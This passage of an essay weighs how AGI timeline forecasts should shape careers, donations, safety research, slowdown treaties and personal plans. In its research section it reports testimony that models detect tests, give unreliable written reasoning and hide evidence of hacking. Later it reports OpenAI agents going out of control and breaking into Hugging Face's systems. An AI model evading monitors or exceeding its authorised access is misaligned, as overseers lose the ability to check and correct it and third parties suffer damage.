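Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people were correcting an earlier failure to react. The record gives this some support. Under the AI Futures Project's own models, an acceleration like the one METR estimated had been very unlikely by November, and Ajeya Cotra's article admitting that she had underestimated AI has "again" in its title. Such surprises should be rare if people in this community were biased only towards expecting too much.

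Each complaint could be true of different people. Some may have ignored months of company statements and then overreacted when METR, an organisation they trusted, said something similar.

### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics also have reputations to protect. A professor who has argued for years that language models are a dead end would lose standing if one became an AGI, and Yann LeCun's company depends on investors who think a different approach will win. People who find talk of superintelligence absurd rarely take jobs at AI safety nonprofits, and their colleagues elsewhere may agree with them as readily as staff at those nonprofits agree with one another.

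Skeptics can also react unevenly to news. Critics of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results focused on the gap between its two scores and ignored how big an advance even the lower one was. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal had no obvious stake in AI failing, so caution can cause large errors even without self-interest.

Some people with longer timelines have publicly changed their minds. Erdil now forecasts much earlier dates than in the debate with Matthew Barnett. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then withdrew much of that support and explained why.

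Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. Amodei, for example, was right that AI would come to write nearly all of Anthropic's code but wrong about when. A fair assessment of his forecast counts both the eventual 90%, which sceptics can overlook, and the delay, which believers can overlook even though a timeline is meant to predict timing.

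Vague forecasts are also hard to test. "AGI is a long way off" is compatible with almost any result, and so is "AGI is just around the corner" if the expected date keeps being postponed. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, worried about the second of these and compared it to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while repeating itself. Valentine suggested that the rationalist community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as it did in June 2025. Valentine could not say exactly what would count as the same, and AI has already changed a great deal since then. Sceptics could likewise name a result that would change their minds if it came before a stated date.

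## How the expectation changes what its holders do

People who expect AGI by 2030 have reasons to change jobs, give money away sooner and press for laws that others would leave until later. But people who expect it at very different times can sensibly make the same choice, because the choice also depends on how long each option takes to produce results and how much it would achieve.

### How much a date should matter

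Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. The slow one is worth 10 if AGI comes after 2031 and nothing if it comes sooner, while the fast one is worth 4 either way. If *p* is the researcher's probability of AGI by the end of 2031, the slow project's expected value is 10 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 4 when *p* is below 60%. That value is 8 at 20% and 5 at 50%, so researchers with either forecast should choose the slow project.

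Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree by about this much on the chance that AI will beat every human expert before 2029, but in their November conversation they agreed that the world should be preparing for it. Kokotajlo said only that the chance was above 50%. If the two projects depended on that milestone and date, he would choose the same one as Erdil if his estimate were 55% and the other if it were 65%.

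The threshold also depends on how much the fast project would achieve if AGI came early. A common argument for acting as if time is short is that each person's work would matter more if AGI came early, because few others would have prepared. By 2050, many others will have had time to help. But someone who changes fields now might achieve very little before 2028, which would make the fast project less valuable if AGI came by then.

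| Value of the fast project if AGI comes by 2031 | Chance of AGI by 2031 above which it is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 43% |

The slow project's values are the same in every row, and the fast project is always worth 4 if AGI comes later. In the last row, someone who gives near-term AGI a 20% chance should choose differently from someone who gives it 50%. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore plan for AGI in 2028 while thinking 2045 more likely, but should say so, or other people will mistake the plan for a forecast.

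A whole community can also divide its effort. The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth, which is a reason to prepare for several possible dates. Suppose each project would achieve its original value, 10 or 4, if everyone worked on it, and that its value is proportional to the square root of the number of people working on it. The best share of people for the slow project is 80% if the chance of AGI by 2031 is 20%, 61% if it is 50%, and 36% if it is 70%. New evidence should therefore move only some of the people, and an individual should ask which dates everyone else is neglecting.

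### Careers advice and the argument over other causes

The best-documented change is at 80,000 Hours, which announced on 20 March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI (Bowerman 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still produced plenty of material on other subjects.

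80,000 Hours explained its shift towards AGI in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It thought that AGI could plausibly come soon, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence events before laws and norms settled. It expected to publish hardly any new articles unrelated to AGI. It kept its old material online and continued to list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. In *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that 80,000 Hours planned to devote roughly 80% of its new podcasts and other content to AGI. The organisation has since restarted its headhunting programme and launched a video programme.

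80,000 Hours has already pushed back its dates for AGI. Its original announcement called AGI by 2030 plausible, and its website used the same wording until January 2026, when it changed to "within the next decade". The organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It has kept its new strategy, which makes sense because careers advice works fairly slowly. A student who reads an article today may need three or four years to become useful, so helping people enter the field would achieve more if AGI came in 2033 than in 2028.

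The organisation acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected. It hoped others would start careers services for subjects such as nuclear security, and it pointed readers interested in animal welfare to an existing service, Animal Advocacy Careers. It also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

Forum users objected to more than the timelines. One critic argued that comparing causes had been the core of effective altruism, and that 80,000 Hours was now in effect declaring the analysis finished. Koehler, replying for the organisation, said that people trying to do good have always had to choose some intermediate outcome to aim at. That is true, but a reader who wants to compare AI with malaria prevention still needs someone to keep the comparison up to date. The user who reported the 80% figure complained about the lack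 of public consultation. Another, untanglerfish, suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030.

That last suggestion is a good one, because it would make the harm from being wrong temporary. 80,000 Hours has said it plans to identify signs that the strategy is failing, but a public threshold would be harder to reinterpret later. The threshold would have to be demanding, because AI could pass almost any benchmark that people chose in 2025 and still be far from AGI.

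Short timelines alone are a weak argument against work on global health. A mosquito net protects a child this year, whatever happens in 2030, and much of this work pays off as quickly. Anyone who recommends leaving it has to argue that work on AI does more good, which also depends on how dangerous AI is and whether an extra person can reduce the danger. Timelines matter more for projects with distant benefits, such as a new medical school or a fifteen-year campaign to change farming practices. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people in every cause to consider projects that pay off sooner.

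### Grants and donations

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in this area, in 2019 to work on a team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) reports that an early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Only the first was about timing, and a funder could reject it and still support safety research because the stakes were so high. The growth of spending on AI safety is therefore a poor measure of how many funders have short timelines.

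For an individual donor, the expected date of AGI affects when to give as well as what to support. Suppose a donor has $1 million for AI safety and could invest it for ten years at 7% a year, which would turn it into about $1.97 million. If the money would be useless after AGI arrived, waiting would be better only if the chance of AGI within ten years were below about 49%. A donor who put that chance at 20% would expect waiting to yield $1.57 million in useful giving, while one who put it at 60% would expect $0.79 million. The calculation leaves out the fact that researchers funded today can train others, which is another reason to give now.

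Anthropic's staff may soon make many such decisions. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion public company whose people include effective altruists, and a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it. If the effective altruists among its shareholders give away much of their new wealth, their timelines could affect charities that have nothing to do with AI. It is too early to know how much they will give or to whom.

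Governments have also begun to pay for safety research. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026 to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Both governments could have made this commitment without expecting AGI by 2030, since AI agents had caused serious security incidents that summer.

### Research that can finish in time

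A safety researcher who expects automated AI research in 2027 will prefer projects that help with the systems companies have now or will have next year. Examples include monitoring AI agents, testing models for deception and protecting their weights from theft. A researcher who expects AGI in 2050 has time to spend ten years on a theory of how to give a machine reliable goals. The two could reasonably disagree about which projects are urgent while agreeing that all are worthwhile.

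Fast projects may also go out of date quickly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that today's checks on AI are likely to get worse. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done. A method for spotting bad intentions in a model's written reasoning might take a year to develop and work for only another year. It could still be worth developing if the dangerous period falls within that second year.

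LawZero is trying to build a different kind of AI, which is slow work. Bengio says that LawZero and similar groups lack both time and people. If AGI is coming in 2027, the project will probably finish too late unless something slows the AI companies down. Some researchers who expect AGI soon may therefore do more for safety by campaigning for a delay than by starting a long project that depends on one.

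They can also leave some of the work to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing failings that existing tests could measure. If that continues, a person who spends 2027 on such a problem may finish just as AI becomes able to solve it in a day. It would then be better to work on what AI still does badly, such as deciding what the tests should measure. *TASTE* suggests that AI was also still bad at judging proposals. But waiting for AI to help is risky if the help arrives only shortly before the danger.

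There is little systematic evidence on how many researchers have changed projects for these reasons. Surveying safety researchers on their timelines and the date by which they expect their current project to matter would show whether their work matches their beliefs.

### Campaigning for a slowdown

The most detailed political proposal from people with short timelines is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five colleagues published on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project stresses in its *AI 2040* announcement that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence for ever but can slow it down until the world is ready.

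Plan A would work much like an arms control treaty. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it has these main parts:

- *Membership.* The US and China would begin, and every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join.
- *Regulation.* Each country would regulate its own companies, and all of them could check what the others were doing.
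- *Verification.* About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the system might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.
- *Reversibility.* If the deal broke down, each side could disable the data centres that the other had built under it. A rival might hold a kill switch, or the US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without starting a world war.

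Research on aligning and controlling AI would continue during the delay. *A short summary of AI 2040* contrasts the delay with "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause, which the AI Futures Project rejects. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. The project's plan drew criticism from people who want faster AI progress and dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

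If LEAP's median forecast is right, AGI will not arrive until 2050. A treaty that delays superintelligence until 2040 would then delay very little, but countries would still pay for inspections and lose some useful research. There may be too little time to negotiate the treaty if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right. Plan A assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but within four months of publishing it, the group was forecasting automated researchers in 2027.

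Kokotajlo presented a simpler version to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He put the chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He asked for far more transparency. OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one incident in which its AI agents went out of control, and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%.

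Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of the cut's effect. Reducing researchers' share of computing power from half to a tenth leaves them with a fifth of what they had, and 0.2^0.45 is about 0.48, so software would improve at about half its current rate. The slowdown would be greater if the same chips also run the AI that does much of the research. Kokotajlo proposed judging any promise to slow down by whether the trend towards automated research bends downwards, which is a better test than a chief executive's word.

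A break-in that July gave the senators a more immediate reason to listen than a forecast. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead. Hawley's idea may be easier to pass than a treaty because people can support it without any view on AGI.

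Other politicians have gone further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that, unlike Plan A, would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Calls to slow down were already common before METR reported in November on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry on 12 September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's report made the calls more urgent. Five days after it appeared, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the ideal response would be an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to make an automated researcher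 safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Putting the pause before the treaty makes sense if AGI is expected sooner, because a few companies can stop training faster than two governments can agree on inspections. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as each company trusts the others to keep it. It would also be hard to maintain for the years a treaty might take, especially if Chinese companies did not join.

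### Leaving the companies or staying

People who think AI companies are close to something dangerous have to decide whether to work for them. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed at the company, and the two men seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about where a worried person can do the most good.

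A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) appealed to researchers to follow Coxon. He wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He did not judge those who stay, but asked them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the companies' effort. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

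Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at an AI company, mainly that staff have far more information and resources than the public. A company that loses its most cautious employees will probably keep building AI, with fewer people to object. Outsiders also depend on the companies' cooperation, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction to Coxon and left a grant-maker in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude, a job that hardly exists outside AI companies.

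Short timelines strengthen the arguments both for staying at an AI company and for leaving. If automated research begins in 2027, the people already inside the company will be the ones who can check what it does, and a researcher who leaves now may need a year to become equally useful elsewhere. But an employee's help to the company also takes effect sooner, when there is less time to correct a mistake. Much depends on the job, since a person who can delay an unsafe release has a stronger case for staying than one whose work mainly reassures customers.

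Some jobs fall between building AI and working entirely from the outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains why he moved to METR, which inspects AI companies without being part of one. He thinks that AI agents smarter than any living person could exist within a couple of years, and that competition leads every leading company to spend too little on safety. He also thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

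### Saving, study and children

There is little evidence on personal decisions. For job changes, it consists mostly of cases like these, which are a poor sample because all of these people already worked on AI or its risks, and because news outlets rarely report on an employee who considers leaving and then stays. These people also had reasons other than when they expected AGI to arrive. Kokotajlo says he left OpenAI partly because he was losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely.

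There is even less evidence about whether people with short timelines save less, leave university or put off having children. Researchers who survey people about their AI forecasts seldom ask what they have done in response. Interest rates suggest that investors as a whole still plan for a long future, but they cannot show how a group as small as a few thousand people in Berkeley behaves. Anecdotes are not a reliable substitute, because people are more likely to repeat a story about someone who stops paying into a pension than one about someone who worries about AI and keeps paying.

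For such decisions, how easily a mistake can be reversed may matter more than the median forecast year for AGI. A student who leaves a degree for an AI job can often return to it. Someone who stops saving at 30 and finds at 50 that AGI has not arrived has lost twenty years of returns, and a couple who wait ten years to have children may no longer be able to. Even someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2031 at 60% has, by their own estimate, a 40% chance of needing an ordinary life plan after that.

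### The costs of acting on the wrong date

80,000 Hours compares the disagreement among experts to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not. A sensible passenger would see reason to act even without a consensus. The comparison shows that people can have reason to act on the possibility of AGI soon without thinking it likely. But cancelling a flight is a much smaller sacrifice than halting AI research or leaving a career in medicine, so what each response would sacrifice matters as well as the odds.

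If AGI comes late, the people who prepared for 2028 will have neglected other problems. Effective altruism would have fewer people with experience in global health or nuclear security, and some of the lost work would be hard to make up. Warnings about AGI would also lose credibility. Kokotajlo testified that there was an even chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, many senators would probably remember his testimony as a false alarm, even though he had said this was as likely as not. They might then ignore a better-founded warning in 2035.

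Governments could also pass bad laws in a hurry. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but says that people understand much less about how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The institute still supports some preparation now, partly because if governments wait, disruption from AI could cause a political backlash and poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

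If AGI comes early and nobody has prepared, the losses could be much larger and irreversible. Governments would have no inspectors who understood the systems, no agreed way to check a rival's data centres and no legal power to stop a training run. They could not create all of these in the few months that some forecasts put between an automated researcher and superintelligence. This difference in the size of the losses is the best argument for preparing even if early AGI is fairly unlikely. The argument supports cheap preparation more clearly than expensive preparation, though, because even a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any cost.

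Some measures would help on any timeline. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* begins by calling for AI companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research. This information would warn governments if AGI is near and help correct exaggerated fears if it is not. It might also settle disputes such as the one over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra chips. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect AI's effects to come slowly, urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better protection against cyberattacks or engineered diseases would be useful even if AI never got any better.

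Such measures may still be too weak if AGI arrives on the earliest predicted dates. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, so he wants more time. Transparency alone would not provide that time, but preparing to slow down could make it easier to get later. Plan A estimates that verification would add between $50 million and $500 million to the cost of a $50 billion data centre. If AGI is decades away, most of that money would have bought little, but the loss would be small compared with the cost of the data centre.
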